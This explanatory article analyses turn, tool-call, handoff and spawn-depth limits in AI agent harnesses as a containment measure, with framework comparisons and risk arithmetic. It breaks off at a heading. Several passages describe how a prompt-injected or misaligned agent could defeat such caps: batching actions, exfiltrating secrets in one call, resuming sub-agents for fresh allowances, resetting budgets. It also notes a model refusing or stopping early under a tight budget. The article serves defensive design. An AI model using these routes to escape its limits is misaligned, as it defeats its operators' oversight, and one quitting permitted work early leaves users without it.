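# Limits on tool calls, handoffs and delegation as a way to contain AI agents

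## What are call and delegation limits, and what are they meant to stop?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again until it finishes the task. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, runs the loop and carries out the actions. Call and delegation limits are harness settings that cap how many times the loop can repeat, how many actions the agent can request, how often it can pass its task to another agent, and how long a chain of helper agents can grow. When a count reaches its cap, the harness intervenes, even if the agent hasn't finished.

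Many developers set these caps to keep a program from running forever and to avoid the resulting bill. Some people have the much more ambitious hope that a cap will also limit the damage from an agent that an attacker has tricked, or one that pursues goals its developers never intended.

### One job, step by step

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for the company's agent-building toolkit, gives an example in which a user asks a coding agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. The model first outputs a request to run the tests. The harness runs them and returns the output, which shows three failures. The model then outputs requests to read two files, the code and its tests. Next it outputs requests to make an edit and rerun the tests, and all three pass. Its last response is a sentence of plain text with no request, so the loop ends.

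A tool call is a request by the model to run a function, such as one that reads a file or runs a command. The model only produces the request, and the harness either carries it out or blocks it. A turn is one pass of the loop, made up of one model response and the execution of any tool calls it contains. The repair took four turns and five tool calls, because two of the responses contained two calls each. The whole repair took place in one session, which is a continuous run or conversation for which the harness keeps a single history and set of counters.

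Suppose that in its second turn the agent also asks the harness to start another agent to search the rest of the project for code that depends on auth.ts. This is delegation, in which the first agent stays in charge, gives away part of the task and receives the result. The second agent is called a sub-agent and has its own loop. If it needs six turns, with one tool call in each of the first five, the whole job takes ten turns and eleven tool calls, counting the call that started the sub-agent. The first agent's own history shows only four turns and six calls.

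In a handoff, by contrast, the first agent stops running the task. In OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its toolkit, a "homework triage" agent receives a question about the first US president and passes it to a history tutor, which then answers the user directly. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, the harness simply replaces the current agent with the new one and runs the loop again.

### What the limits count, and what they leave uncounted

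A turn limit caps how many times the agent's loop runs. With a limit of two tool-using turns, Anthropic's agent would have run the tests, read the files and stopped before the edit. A tool-call limit caps the individual requests within those turns. If a model batches its work, a response with twenty file-read requests counts as one turn but twenty tool calls.

A handoff limit caps the number of times agents can transfer control, which stops two agents from endlessly passing the same customer back and forth. Spawn depth is the number of delegation links between the first agent and a given sub-agent. The helper in the repair job is at depth one, and any helper it started would be at depth two. A depth limit caps the length of a delegation chain but not the number of sub-agents at each level. With a maximum depth of one, the first agent could still start fifty helpers unless the harness also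 caps fan-out, the number of sub-agents that one agent starts directly.

Developers often set these limits alongside others that measure consumption. The sample configuration in Docker's *Budget*, a page on capping agent runs, allows a run 50 cents, 100,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) and ten minutes. These measures are only loosely related to what an agent does in the world. An agent can use many tokens on reasoning without affecting anything, and it can delete a folder using almost no money, tokens or time. A dollar also buys far more calls with a cheap model than with an expensive one, and a slow test suite can use up the ten minutes in a single call.

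Limits on how many agents can run at once, or on how fast an agent can make calls, do not cap the total. An agent limited to one helper at a time can still use a thousand of them in sequence. An agent limited to a certain number of calls per minute can still make any number of calls if it has enough time.

### Loops, bills and harm

The simplest reason to cap an agent's calls is that agents get stuck. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built a scanner that searches an agent's source code for cycles that can keep calling a model or a tool with no effective limit. They ran it on 6,549 public projects and confirmed 68 such cycles in 47 of them. One was in a virtual assistant that NVIDIA publishes as a template. As long as the model's replies were empty, the code kept adding a message telling it to respond with a real output and calling it again.

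Forty-seven projects are fewer than one in a hundred. The true share of agents that can run away is probably higher, because the scanner finds only problems visible in the code's structure, and Hou and colleagues left out agents that stay busy without making progress. They also point out that having a limit somewhere is not enough, because a turn cap on an inner agent does not stop an outer loop from restarting it.

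Cost is the second reason, and it is hard to separate from the first. Hou and colleagues judged that 65 of their 68 cycles could exhaust a budget for model use. Avilla (2026), in *Budgets*, a guide for Anthropic's customers, gives the example of a coding agent that retries an unreliable test until morning. LiteLLM, a gateway through which companies route their model traffic, offers a cap on model calls and a cap on dollars, and its documentation, *Agent Iteration Budgets*, presents both as controls on runaway cost. Sometimes an outsider raises the cost on purpose. *Agentic Resource Consumption*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US research organisation MITRE, covers planted instructions that push an agent into making needless queries or repeatedly delegating to itself.

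The remaining aim is to limit the harm a misdirected or misaligned agent can do. A misdirected agent follows someone else's instructions, typically because an attacker hid them in a web page or file it read (a prompt injection). A misaligned agent pursues goals of its own that conflict with what its developers or users want.

A cap that stops a stuck agent won't necessarily stop a hostile one. Caps limit the damage from loops and large bills because that damage grows with the number of calls. Halving the permitted calls cuts the worst possible bill roughly in half, assuming the calls cost about the same. This holds even against MITRE's attacker, who tries to drive up the number of calls. Other harms need not grow that way. In the repair job, the agent ran the tests through a command line. Given network access, it could use the same command line to send the project's passwords to a stranger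 in a single call, which even a cap of five would allow.

Developers also can't eliminate the danger by lowering the cap. To stop accidental loops without interrupting legitimate work, they have to set it above the length of an ordinary task, and an agent with bad instructions can use everything below it. Such an agent may also adapt to the cap, which a faulty retry loop never does. It can take the most important step first, or put a hundred deletions into one script and run it with a single call. So even if a year of logs shows that the cap caught every stuck agent, that is very little evidence that it would stop a hostile one.

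Call limits can help against harmful projects that take many steps, such as guessing a password or copying out a large database one record at a time. *Input threats*, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes widely used security guidance, includes the arithmetic for a rate limit. At one interaction per minute, an attack that needs 10,000 interactions takes about a week, which is long enough for somebody to notice. A cap on the total below 10,000 would be stronger, since the attack would never finish, provided the attacker could not start again with a fresh count. A limit therefore protects when the harm needs far more calls than the honest task does. OWASP's caveat that resource limits "do not prevent all harm within the allocated budget" applies when the harm needs only one call.

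### Containment, and why a counter appeals

In AI safety, containment means a bound that holds whatever the model intends. A counter in the harness provides such a bound on the thing it counts. Before executing a tool call, the harness checks how many calls it has already executed and refuses if that number has reached the cap *N*. The number of executed calls therefore never exceeds *N*, no matter what the model outputs. The bound is the same whether the model is confused, hijacked or scheming against its operators.

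This guarantee is unusually clear and takes little work to provide. The check is a few lines of code that anyone can read, and comparing two integers takes almost no computation, whereas having a second model review every action costs money and takes time. The check also doesn't depend on the model's written reasoning, which many monitoring schemes read for signs of trouble. OWASP cautions that such reasoning is itself model output and may not reflect the computation behind it. *The Agent That Wouldn't Stop* (2026), a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, describes step budgets as "containment, not optimisation", because making each step cheaper doesn't help if the number of steps is unlimited.

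The guarantee holds only if every action passes through the harness that does the counting and the agent cannot change the counter or the cap. A coding agent with broad access to the machine it runs on may be able to violate both conditions.

An instruction in the prompt does not guarantee that an agent will stop. If a developer writes "stop after twenty steps" in the prompt, a capable model will often comply, but it may also lose count, read a planted instruction to continue, or pursue a goal of its own that requires more steps. The limit then depends on the model's behavior, which containment is not supposed to rely on. OWASP's *General controls* states, "Policies in system prompts are not enforceable controls." (A system prompt is the developer's standing instruction to the model.) Agents ordinarily finish by sending a response with no tool calls, which has the same weakness. Hou and colleagues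 do not accept such an exit as a bound, because the model's output controls it.

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that falls between a prompt and a cap. The developer states how many tokens the whole job may use, and Anthropic's servers show the model a running countdown. The count is reliable, but the budget does not force the model to stop. Anthropic calls it "a soft hint, not a hard cap" and warns that the model may exceed the budget when interrupting an action would do more damage than finishing it. A separate, enforced limit cuts off any single response at a fixed length.

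With a soft limit, an agent that can see its remaining budget can write up what it has found before it runs out, whereas a hard stop might leave a file half edited. Soft limits can also make an agent too cautious. Anthropic reports that a model with an obviously inadequate budget may decline the task or stop early. A developer can sensibly use both a countdown for an orderly finish and an enforced cap in case the countdown fails, though only the enforced cap counts as containment.

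### Who recommends them

Toolmakers recommend these limits, mostly to control costs. Anthropic calls a budget a good default for agents in production, but its toolkit sets no turn or spending limit unless the developer does. The fullest recommendations come from OWASP, which has published two lists relevant to agents.

On August 3, 2026, OWASP published a new edition of its general list of risks for applications built on language models, which it says is based on thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). Unbounded consumption, the risk that an application allows uncontrolled use of a model, ranks sixth, according to both SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* and Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. It ranked tenth in the 2025 edition. The method also changed, which weakens the higher rank as evidence that the problem is growing. Michael Bargury of the security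 company Zenity, quoted in OWASP's announcement (OWASP, 2026), says this edition is the first to check the community's ranking against incident records on a large scale.

The harm that worries safety researchers falls under excessive agency, which ranks third and means giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than it should have. A call limit addresses unbounded consumption directly, but it addresses excessive agency only in part, by shortening the run, because it leaves the agent's permissions unchanged. The other list, which OWASP (2025) released on December 9, 2025, covers agents specifically and focuses on autonomy. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports the list's principle of "least agency", which is to grant an agent only the minimum autonomy that a safe, bounded task requires.

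In its detailed guidance, OWASP recommends caps for each agent and each session on tool calls, outbound requests and orchestration steps, with tighter caps for agents that handle untrusted content. The software around the agent has to enforce these caps, and exceeding one should end the run cleanly and raise an alert. For delegation, OWASP recommends a maximum chain depth and a central policy engine that checks the whole chain, so that agents do not validate their own links. It also recommends a running ledger of each session's actions, to catch a series of individually permitted steps that add up to a violation. Under the guidance, a human or an automated policy check should still approve a payment, a bulk write or a change of privileges before it happens, however few calls the agent has made.

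## How do agent frameworks count, and what happens at the limit?

Most agent frameworks, the libraries that supply a ready-made harness, offer a turn limit. The counting takes only a few lines:

```
turns = 0
repeat:
    if turns >= max_turns:
        stop with reason "turn limit"
    response = call_model(history)
    turns = turns + 1
    if response contains no tool calls:
        return response
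    for each tool call in response:
        execute it and add the result to history
```

The counter goes up by one with each model response. Before calling the model again, the harness compares the counter with the limit and blocks the call if the limit has been reached. It doesn't block any tool calls, because it has already processed every request in the previous response. The counter resets to zero when the harness restarts the loop, and frameworks differ on when that happens.

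Repairing auth.ts took three turns with tool calls and a fourth for the closing sentence. Suppose the limit is three. The counter starts at 0, and the harness raises it by one after each call to the model. The agent runs the tests in the first turn, reads the two files in the second, and makes the edit and reruns the tests in the third. The tests pass, but the counter has reached 3, so the harness doesn't call the model a fourth time. The bug is fixed, but the run ends with an error and no final message. Anthropic therefore tells developers to set the limit to the number of turns with tool calls plus one.

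That advice is fairly new. In an earlier version of the same documentation, Anthropic said the limit counted only turns that use tools, so a limit of three would have been enough. A developer who set a limit by the old wording could get an error at the end of a successful job.

### One turn, many tool calls

OpenAI's Agents SDK has a default limit of ten turns, and since version 0.16.0 developers have been able to switch it off by setting it to `None`. A turn can include many tool calls, so ten turns might cover ten file reads or two hundred.

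TanStack's *maxIterations*, the documentation for a similar setting in a web-development library, warns about exactly this and advises developers who want a tool-call budget to add a check before each call. Such a check belongs inside the last loop of the pseudocode:

```
    for each tool call in response:
        if calls >= max_calls:
            add "refused: call limit" to history
        else:
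            calls = calls + 1
            execute it and add the result to history
```

If the limit is five and a response contains twenty requests, the harness runs five and returns refusals for the other fifteen. It raises the counter before it executes each call, so a call that crashes still counts. Refusing calls in this way doesn't end the run. Anthropic notes that when a harness denies a tool call, the model typically tries a different approach or reports that it can't proceed. A stuck agent could keep making requests and receiving refusals, with every response billed. A developer who uses this check therefore also needs a turn limit or a rule that the first refusal ends the run.

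Concurrent calls can exceed a limit if the harness doesn't count them carefully. Anthropic's toolkit can run read-only calls at the same time, while it runs calls that change something one after another. If the limit is five and two concurrent calls each read a count of four before either has raised it, both are allowed and six calls run. To prevent this, the harness has to check and raise the counter in a single step that no other call can interrupt.

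LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, limits the number of steps a graph takes, according to LangChain's *GraphRecursionError*. The setting is called `recursion_limit`, although that name suggests a cap on functions that call themselves or agents that start other agents. A LangGraph agent is a graph whose nodes are pieces of code, such as one that calls the model and one that executes tools. A scheduler runs the graph in steps, and several nodes or tool calls can run in the same step.

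The name `recursionLimit` has confused developers. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a thread on LangChain's forum, nirgi described a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls that finished normally under a limit of 50. Another user, pawel-twardziak, worked out from the source code that each model call takes one step, and so does each round of tool calls, however many calls the round contains. Seventeen model calls with about 16 rounds of tool calls between them add up to between 33 and 35 steps.

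Other code attached to the agent uses up steps too. LangChain lets developers insert hooks, small functions that run at set points, for example to trim the history before each model call. Let *R* be the limit, *s* the number of hooks that run once at the start or end of the run, and *h* the number that run before or after every model call. Each hook of either type takes a step of its own, so the maximum number of model calls *N* in the forum's derivation satisfies

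*N* ≤ (*R* − *s*) / (*h* + 2).

With a limit of 50 and no hooks, the agent gets 25 model calls. With one hook at the start and one before each model call, it gets 16. Adding a harmless logging hook can therefore shorten the agent's run by about a third, even if the limit stays the same. The thread's advice is to set LangChain's separate limits on model calls and tool calls to what the product needs, for instance 15 and 60, and leave `recursion_limit` at around 200 to catch runaway bugs. This is sound advice for any framework, because a limit is easiest to reason about when it counts what the developer wants to restrict.

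### Handoffs, delegation and depth

In OpenAI's toolkit, the turn limit applies to the whole run, so a handoff does not start a new count. In the homework example, the triage agent's response uses one of the ten turns and leaves nine for the history tutor. Two agents that keep passing a customer back and forth will hit the default limit after ten responses. But a developer can also build a handoff by ending the first run and starting a new one for the second agent, which then has a full ten turns. The user may notice no difference.

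Delegation usually starts a new count. OpenAI's toolkit lets a developer present one agent to another as a tool. OpenAI describes the result as a nested run, which can have its own turn limit, set to five in one code sample. The whole nested run counts as one tool call in the first agent's current turn, so an agent can get more done by delegating than its own limit would allow. Microsoft describes the same arrangement in its agent framework, where the outer agent receives only the final text, not the inner agent's tool calls and retries.

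A depth limit requires a different algorithm, in which the harness records each new agent's depth as its parent's depth plus one. That number doesn't change as the agent works. Anthropic says its coding agent, Claude Code, allows three layers of sub-agents below the main conversation by default. At the third layer, the harness withholds the tool for starting sub-agents, so each sub-agent has to do its work itself. The one exception is a fork, a sub-agent that starts with a copy of its parent's conversation. A fork at the limit still has the tool but gets an error if it uses it. Withholding the tool is tidier because the model doesn't waste turns on requests that are bound to fail.

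Claude Code also limits how many sub-agents can run at once, by default to 20 per session. The count falls whenever a sub-agent finishes. If the model tries to start another while 20 are running, it gets an error that includes an instruction not to retry. Resuming a finished sub-agent adds to the count but isn't checked against the limit, so more than 20 can run at once. Claude Code does not limit the total number of sub-agents a session can start.

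OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, has a looser default for depth and stricter ones for breadth. *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives a maximum depth of five, with at most five active children per agent. Each session can have up to eight of the child runs it started executing at once. Each nested agent gets its own allowance of eight, whereas Claude Code's limit of 20 covers the whole session. As in Claude Code, agents at the maximum depth lose the tools for starting others. If the operator lowers the maximum depth, the new limit also applies to existing agents.

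These settings change quickly. Version 2.1.172 of Claude Code was the first to let sub-agents start their own sub-agents, but claudefa.st, a site that follows the product, pointed out that the official documentation still said they couldn't. Anthropic now warns that older releases of its toolkit lack some of the limits or have different defaults for them.

### When the count starts over

In Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit from Amazon, each limit covers one invocation, meaning one call from the developer's program to the agent (*strands.types.agent*). Counts do not carry over from one call to the next. The harness checks the limits at the start of each pass through the loop, as in the pseudocode above. It imposes no limits by default.

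OpenAI's toolkit works in much the same way, because the program passes the turn limit to each run. OpenAI treats a run as the response to one user message, so a follow-up question starts a new run. The turn counter then restarts at zero, even if the model receives the entire earlier conversation.

Some tools require a person's approval, and the run stops until the person answers. OpenAI tells developers to treat the stop as a pause in the same run, which keeps the turn count consistent. If a program started a new run after every approval, the agent would get a new allowance of turns each time.

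In Anthropic's toolkit, if a user's message is waiting when the agent hits its turn limit, the harness processes the message and restarts the turn count. Spending, however, keeps counting toward the dollar budget across messages until someone clears the conversation. According to the third-party guide Claude CLI Mastery, Claude Code ignores its turn limit in interactive sessions and applies it only when a program or script runs the agent.

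Guild, a platform for running agents, applies its budgets for model calls and tokens differently depending on how the work began. In a chat, the budgets reset with each user message. When an automatic trigger starts the job, they cover the full tree of agents for the entire run. Guild doesn't give a reason, but the distinction is sensible because a person in a chat has a chance to notice trouble before sending the next message, while an automatic job may have nobody watching it. The weakness is that if another program can send something the harness accepts as a user message, it can also reset the budgets.

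The table covers the main settings. LangChain refers to a default for `recursion_limit` in its guide to the error without giving the number.

| Setting | Unit counted | Default | Scope | When the count starts over | Result at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, `max_turns` | Model responses | 10 | One run, including handoffs | Each new run | Exception, or a fallback answer from the developer |
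| LangChain's LangGraph, `recursion_limit` | Graph steps | Built in, no figure given | One graph run | Each new run | Exception |
| Strands Agents, `turns` | Model responses | None | One invocation | Each invocation | Normal stop with a reason code |
| Anthropic Agent SDK, `max_turns` | Model responses | None | One agent's loop | When it takes up a queued message | Error result without a final answer |
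| Anthropic's Claude Code, nesting | Delegation links | 3 | Every chain in a session | Never, because depth is fixed | No tool for starting sub-agents |
| OpenClaw, nesting | Delegation links | 5 | Every chain below a main agent | Never, because depth is fixed | No tools for starting sub-agents |

### Calls already under way

If the harness checks a turn counter before each model call, the agent can't exceed its turn limit, but one turn can include many tool calls. Strands Agents finishes running any tools the model has already requested before the limit takes effect. If the last permitted response contains twenty requests to delete files, all twenty deletions happen. This keeps the history complete, with a result for every request, so the program can call the agent again later.

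Developers who write their own counters can produce the same effect by accident. In *How to cap tool and sub-agent calls in DeepAgents?*, valtahomes asked LangChain's forum for hard limits on both kinds of call. The sample code in the reply counts each kind separately and checks the counts against limits of five tool calls and two sub-agent calls before each unit of work. The limits are exact if a unit contains one call. If it contains all the calls in a model response, an agent that has made four tool calls can pass the check and then make 20 more, for a total of 24. With batches of up to *k* calls, a limit of *N* allows as many as *N* − 1 + *k*.

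Limits on money and tokens overshoot because the harness can measure what a response used only after it arrives. Anthropic says that spending can pass the cap by the cost of one response, plus whatever any running sub-agents spend before they stop. In *Why --max-budget-usd Is Not a Hard Cap*, Ozmen tested this by asking Claude Code for a 5,000-word essay with a budget of five cents. Claude Code delivered the full essay, which cost 15.2 cents.

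The ratio is high mainly because the budget was so small. Unless sub-agents are running, the overshoot can't exceed the price of the last response, so a similar essay at the end of a five-dollar job would add about 3 percent at most. Late responses tend to cost more than early ones because the harness resends the accumulated history with each call. For the same reason, Strands Agents' count of total tokens grows faster as a run goes on.

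Token counts for OpenAI's hosted agents are best-effort, according to the company's *Observability and usage*. They can be missing and may change later. OpenAI cautions that a missing count does not mean zero. A program that treated it as zero would let the agent run past its token limit.

Guild's harness limits each turn to an hour by default and terminates any command still running when the time is up. This stops a hung command, which a turn counter would never catch because the loop doesn't reach the next check. However, the terminated command may have done only part of its work. That hardly matters for a file search, but stopping a database migration midway could be worse than either finishing it or never starting it.

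### Errors, final answers and second allowances

OpenAI's toolkit and LangGraph raise an exception at the limit, a software error that stops the run unless the developer's program handles it. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that agents often hit the limit in the middle of a series of tool calls. The developer could then retrieve neither a final answer nor the last tool result, although the agent seemed to have completed some of the work. Catching the exception and retrying once produced the same exception. nirgi had the same concern about LangGraph, where the error discards the partial answer unless the program has already saved it.

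Two forum posts don't establish how often this happens, but the problem they describe follows from the design. It can be worse than lost text, because the exception removes the program's copy of the results but doesn't undo any emails the agent sent. A developer who sees only an error may rerun the job from the beginning and send them again.

LangGraph offers two ways to keep the work done before an agent reaches the limit. The program can receive the agent's state after every step and keep the latest one, or it can use a checkpointer, which saves each step to storage. Both methods preserve the messages and tool results. If the developer asked for an answer in a fixed format, that answer will be missing, because the model writes it only in its final turn.

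OpenAI's toolkit can also return a prepared answer instead of raising the exception. In OpenAI's sample code, the user sees a message that the agent couldn't finish within the turn limit, with a suggestion to narrow the request. The developer wrote that text in advance, so returning it requires no further model call, but it doesn't include what the agent found.

A change to OpenAI's toolkit proposed by thomas-lab-openai would force a final answer when a run reaches its limit, giving the model one last turn with all tools switched off. The agent could then report which files it had changed and what remained to be done. The run would go one model response over its limit, but the agent couldn't take any further action without tools. This is close to ideal for containment because the limit on actions holds and the operator still learns what happened.

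Other systems let a person decide whether the work should go on. Guild offers optional dollar budgets, warns administrators when spending reaches 80 percent, and blocks further model calls at 100 percent until the budget period ends or an administrator raises the amount. A LangGraph program with a checkpointer can similarly show someone the saved messages before resuming. In the forum's example, the run starts with a limit of 50 steps and automatically resumes from its last checkpoint with a limit of 200, so a developer who copies the code without adding a human decision has in effect set a higher limit.

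Sometimes another agent decides whether work continues past the limit. When a Claude Code sub-agent reaches its turn limit, the harness labels its output as partial and returns it to the main agent, which can resume the sub-agent. Anthropic describes resumption as a new run of the same agent, and the turn count presumably starts again, since otherwise the sub-agent would stop at once. Guild's one-hour limit works similarly. The calling agent gets a notice that time ran out and can continue the session with another message. This is convenient when a search needed only a few more turns. But if planted instructions have reached the main agent as well, it can keep resuming the sub-agent until the main agent reaches its own limit.

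## How much action does a given set of limits permit?

When an agent with a limit of 25 tool calls can delegate, each sub-agent usually gets 25 calls of its own, and so does every agent that the sub-agents start. The total number of calls therefore depends on how many agents the other limits allow.

### The size of a delegation tree

Suppose each agent can make at most *c* tool calls and start at most *b* sub-agents over its whole life, and the maximum spawn depth is *d*. The first agent is alone at depth zero. It can start *b* agents at depth one, each of those can start *b* more, and so on down to *b*ᵈ agents at the bottom. The largest possible number of agents is

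*A* = 1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ.

Multiplying both sides by *b* and subtracting the original sum cancels all but two terms, which leaves *A*(*b* − 1) = *b*ᵈ⁺¹ − 1. Since each agent makes up to *c* calls, the largest possible number of calls is

*N* = *c*(*b*ᵈ⁺¹ − 1)/(*b* − 1)

whenever *b* is greater than 1. If *b* is 1, the tree is a single chain and *N* is *c*(*d* + 1).

With 25 calls per agent and a fan-out of five, a depth limit of one permits 6 agents and 150 calls, while a depth limit of three permits 156 agents and 3,900 calls. Starting a sub-agent is a tool call, so starting all 155 sub-agents would use 155 calls and leave 3,745 for everything else.

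Most of this activity happens at the maximum depth. That level holds 125 of the 156 agents in the three-level tree, so lowering the depth limit from three to two removes 80 percent of the permitted calls. Halving the calls per agent removes 50 percent, and lowering the fan-out from five to four removes about 46 percent. The user also learns least about the deepest agents. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, only the top-level sub-agent's summary comes back to the user in an interactive Claude Code session.

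If the developer doesn't cap fan-out, the call limit caps it indirectly, because an agent needs one call to start each sub-agent. An agent with 25 calls could use them all to start sub-agents, so *b* becomes 25.

| Maximum depth | Agents, fan-out 5 | Calls, fan-out 5 | Agents, no fan-out cap | Calls, no fan-out cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| 1 | 6 | 150 | 26 | 650 |
| 2 | 31 | 775 | 651 | 16,275 |
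| 3 | 156 | 3,900 | 16,276 | 406,900 |

A turn limit provides even less protection. A single response can contain any number of requests to start sub-agents, so with 25 turns per agent and no fan-out cap, the total number of turns has no upper bound, even at depth one.

The formula also assumes that an agent stops for good once it has used up its calls. If its parent can resume it with a fresh allowance, the fan-out cap loses its effect. At depth one, the first agent could spend five calls starting sub-agents and the other 20 resuming them. That makes 25 runs of 25 calls each, plus the first agent's own 25, for a total of 650 calls, the same as the table gives for no fan-out cap.

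### Which limits bound the total

A depth limit doesn't restrict width, so an agent with 4,000 supplier contracts to check could start a sub-agent for each one even at a maximum depth of one. A fan-out cap doesn't restrict depth. If each agent can make 25 calls and start only one sub-agent, but the developer sets no depth limit, an agent can use 24 calls for work and the last to start a successor. The successor can do the same, and the chain never has to end. Capping both depth and fan-out limits the total number of agents, but without a limit on calls, each agent can keep working indefinitely.

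Many products instead limit how many agents run at once. In OpenAI's hosted service, one agent can start a tree of others, with a default limit of three active sub-agents across the whole tree. The service has no fixed limit on depth or on the total number of agents created. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, defaults to limits of six open agent threads and a depth of one, according to OpenAI's list of its settings.

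A cap on how many agents can run at once limits the total number of calls only when combined with a deadline and a maximum call rate. If *K* agents can run at once and each makes at most *r* calls per minute, they can make at most *KrT* calls in *T* minutes. Suppose a typical helper makes 25 calls in ten minutes, or 2.5 per minute. Over an eight-hour night, three helpers at a time could make 3,600 calls, nearly as many as the whole three-level tree. With Claude Code's default of 20 at a time, they could make 24,000. Anthropic notes that Claude Code doesn't enforce this cap in sessions that use a mode called ultracode.

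The effect of a cap also depends on whether it covers only active agents or every agent started during a job. By the tree formula, OpenClaw's defaults of five active children per agent and a maximum depth of five would let 3,906 agents be active at once. As children finish, their parents can start more, so the total over a whole job can be higher.

A handoff limit caps the length of a chain but not the work done at each stop. Suppose a triage agent can pass a customer's complaint to a billing agent, which can pass it to a disputes agent, with a limit of two handoffs. Without a limit on calls, the billing agent could issue 500 refunds before passing the complaint on. With *h* handoffs and up to *c* calls at each stop, the total is at most *c*(*h* + 1) calls, which is 75 here if each agent gets 25. If each of the three agents could also start its own three-level tree, the maximum would be 11,700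 calls.

A developer can keep the total finite by capping both calls and depth for every agent, as long as stopping an agent never restores the calls it used. A single count covering all the agents would also work and would be much easier to reason about.

### From calls to risk

To turn a number of calls into a risk, the developer needs some estimate of how dangerous each call is. The easiest assumption is that every call has the same probability *p* of causing serious harm, and that the calls are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that a single call does no serious harm is then 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* calls all do none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one serious harm is therefore

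1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For an illustrative *p* of 0.001, this comes to about 14 percent for 150 calls and 98 percent for 3,900.

A developer can also solve the formula for the limit. With the same *p*, keeping the risk at or below 1 percent would allow only ten calls, fewer than the eleven that the earlier repair job needed with its one helper. If calls were that dangerous, no useful call limit would make the job safe, and the developer would have to make the individual calls safer. For a tree of 3,900 calls to meet the 1 percent target, *p* would have to be below about one in 390,000.

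Research on long tasks uses the same mathematics. Ord (2025) suggests in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent might have a constant chance of failing in each stretch of a task, so that doubling the task's length squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing one task would then have a 25 percent chance of finishing a task twice as long. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of 10,664 agent runs, found that this pattern fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, performance dropped abruptly, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a certain length.

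This partly supports the formula, but it concerns failure to complete a task, which is much more common than serious harm and may have different causes. A good fit also doesn't show that the failures are independent. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a typical curve of success against task length could come either from tasks that each have a constant risk of failure but differ in difficulty, or from tasks in which the risk rises as the agent works.

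METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has run many tasks several times with the same agent. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60 percent of cases. Whether an agent fails seems to depend a lot on the task, and less on chance in each run.

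### Some calls matter far more than others

Calls also differ in how much damage they can do. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 publicly available agent tools into those that read data, analyse it or change something outside the agent. The last type's share of use, measured by downloads, rose from 27 percent in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. Most of these tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files, but some can move money.

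Few calls seem to be irreversible. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's model Claude classified 998,481 tool calls by customers and judged 0.8 percent of them to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, 150 calls would include about one irreversible action and 3,900 would include about 31. Nearly half of the classified calls came from software engineering, and an agent that sends invoices all day would have a far higher share of irreversible actions than the average.

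Suppose a job consists of 149 harmless file reads and one bank transfer with a 15 percent chance of going badly wrong. The average risk per call is 0.001, and the formula gives a total risk of 14 percent, close to the true 15. But for a limit of 75 calls, the formula wrongly gives a risk of about 7 percent. The actual risk is still 15 percent if the transfer is the tenth call, and zero if it is the hundredth, because the agent never reaches it.

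A better total would weight each call by the damage it could do. In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) multiply each action's probability of failure by the severity of its consequences. The sum of these products is the expected harm of the whole run, even if the failures are not independent, because expected values always add.

Zhang and colleagues show that a cap on the running total of these estimates guarantees a limit on expected harm only if no estimate is too low, and even a well-calibrated estimator can produce some that are. In their simulation of 20-action runs, adding the cap while keeping the same budget for checks raised the share of runs with a harmful side effect from about 7 percent to 12 percent. Once the total reached the cap, the system used its checks on low-risk actions late in the run. The simulation relied on assumptions about how well each check worked, so these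 figures may not carry over to real agents.

### Failures with a common cause

The agents in a delegation tree are often similar. In OpenAI's hosted service, for example, they all use the same model and can use the same tools. They may also inherit the same mistake. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that an agent typically accepts another agent's flawed result without questioning it, so one early error can spread through the whole system.

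Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured how often two agents fail together. They ran 6,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another that used the same model, and checked whether each agent had broken a fixed set of rules. The first agent failed on 39.4 percent of missions and the second on 37.2 percent. Both failed on 36.3 percent of missions, compared with the 14.6 percent expected if their failures were independent.

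Part of this could be because the first agent's bad work causes the second to fail. But Bhardwaj and colleagues also found a strong link between the failures of agents that never saw each other's output. Using a different model for one of the agents weakened the link but did not remove it. This agrees with *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer.

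Failures in the same-model missions shared causes, so the risk formula, which assumes independence, overestimated the chance of at least one failure. It predicted 62 percent, but the actual figure was 40 percent. It also greatly underestimated how much would go wrong at once.

They also make a call limit less useful. If nine jobs in ten are completely safe, and in the tenth a bad instruction gives every call a 1 percent chance of serious harm, the average is still 0.001 per call. But the chance of at least one harm in 3,900 calls is only about 10 percent, because nine jobs in ten can't cause any. Lowering the limit to 150 calls reduces that chance to about 8 percent, whereas the formula for independent calls gives a drop from 98 percent to 14. The lower limit still reduces the amount of damage, since a bad job would cause about 39 harms in 3,900 calls and one or two in 150, but this helps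 little when the harm can happen only once, such as the leak of a secret.

### When one call is enough

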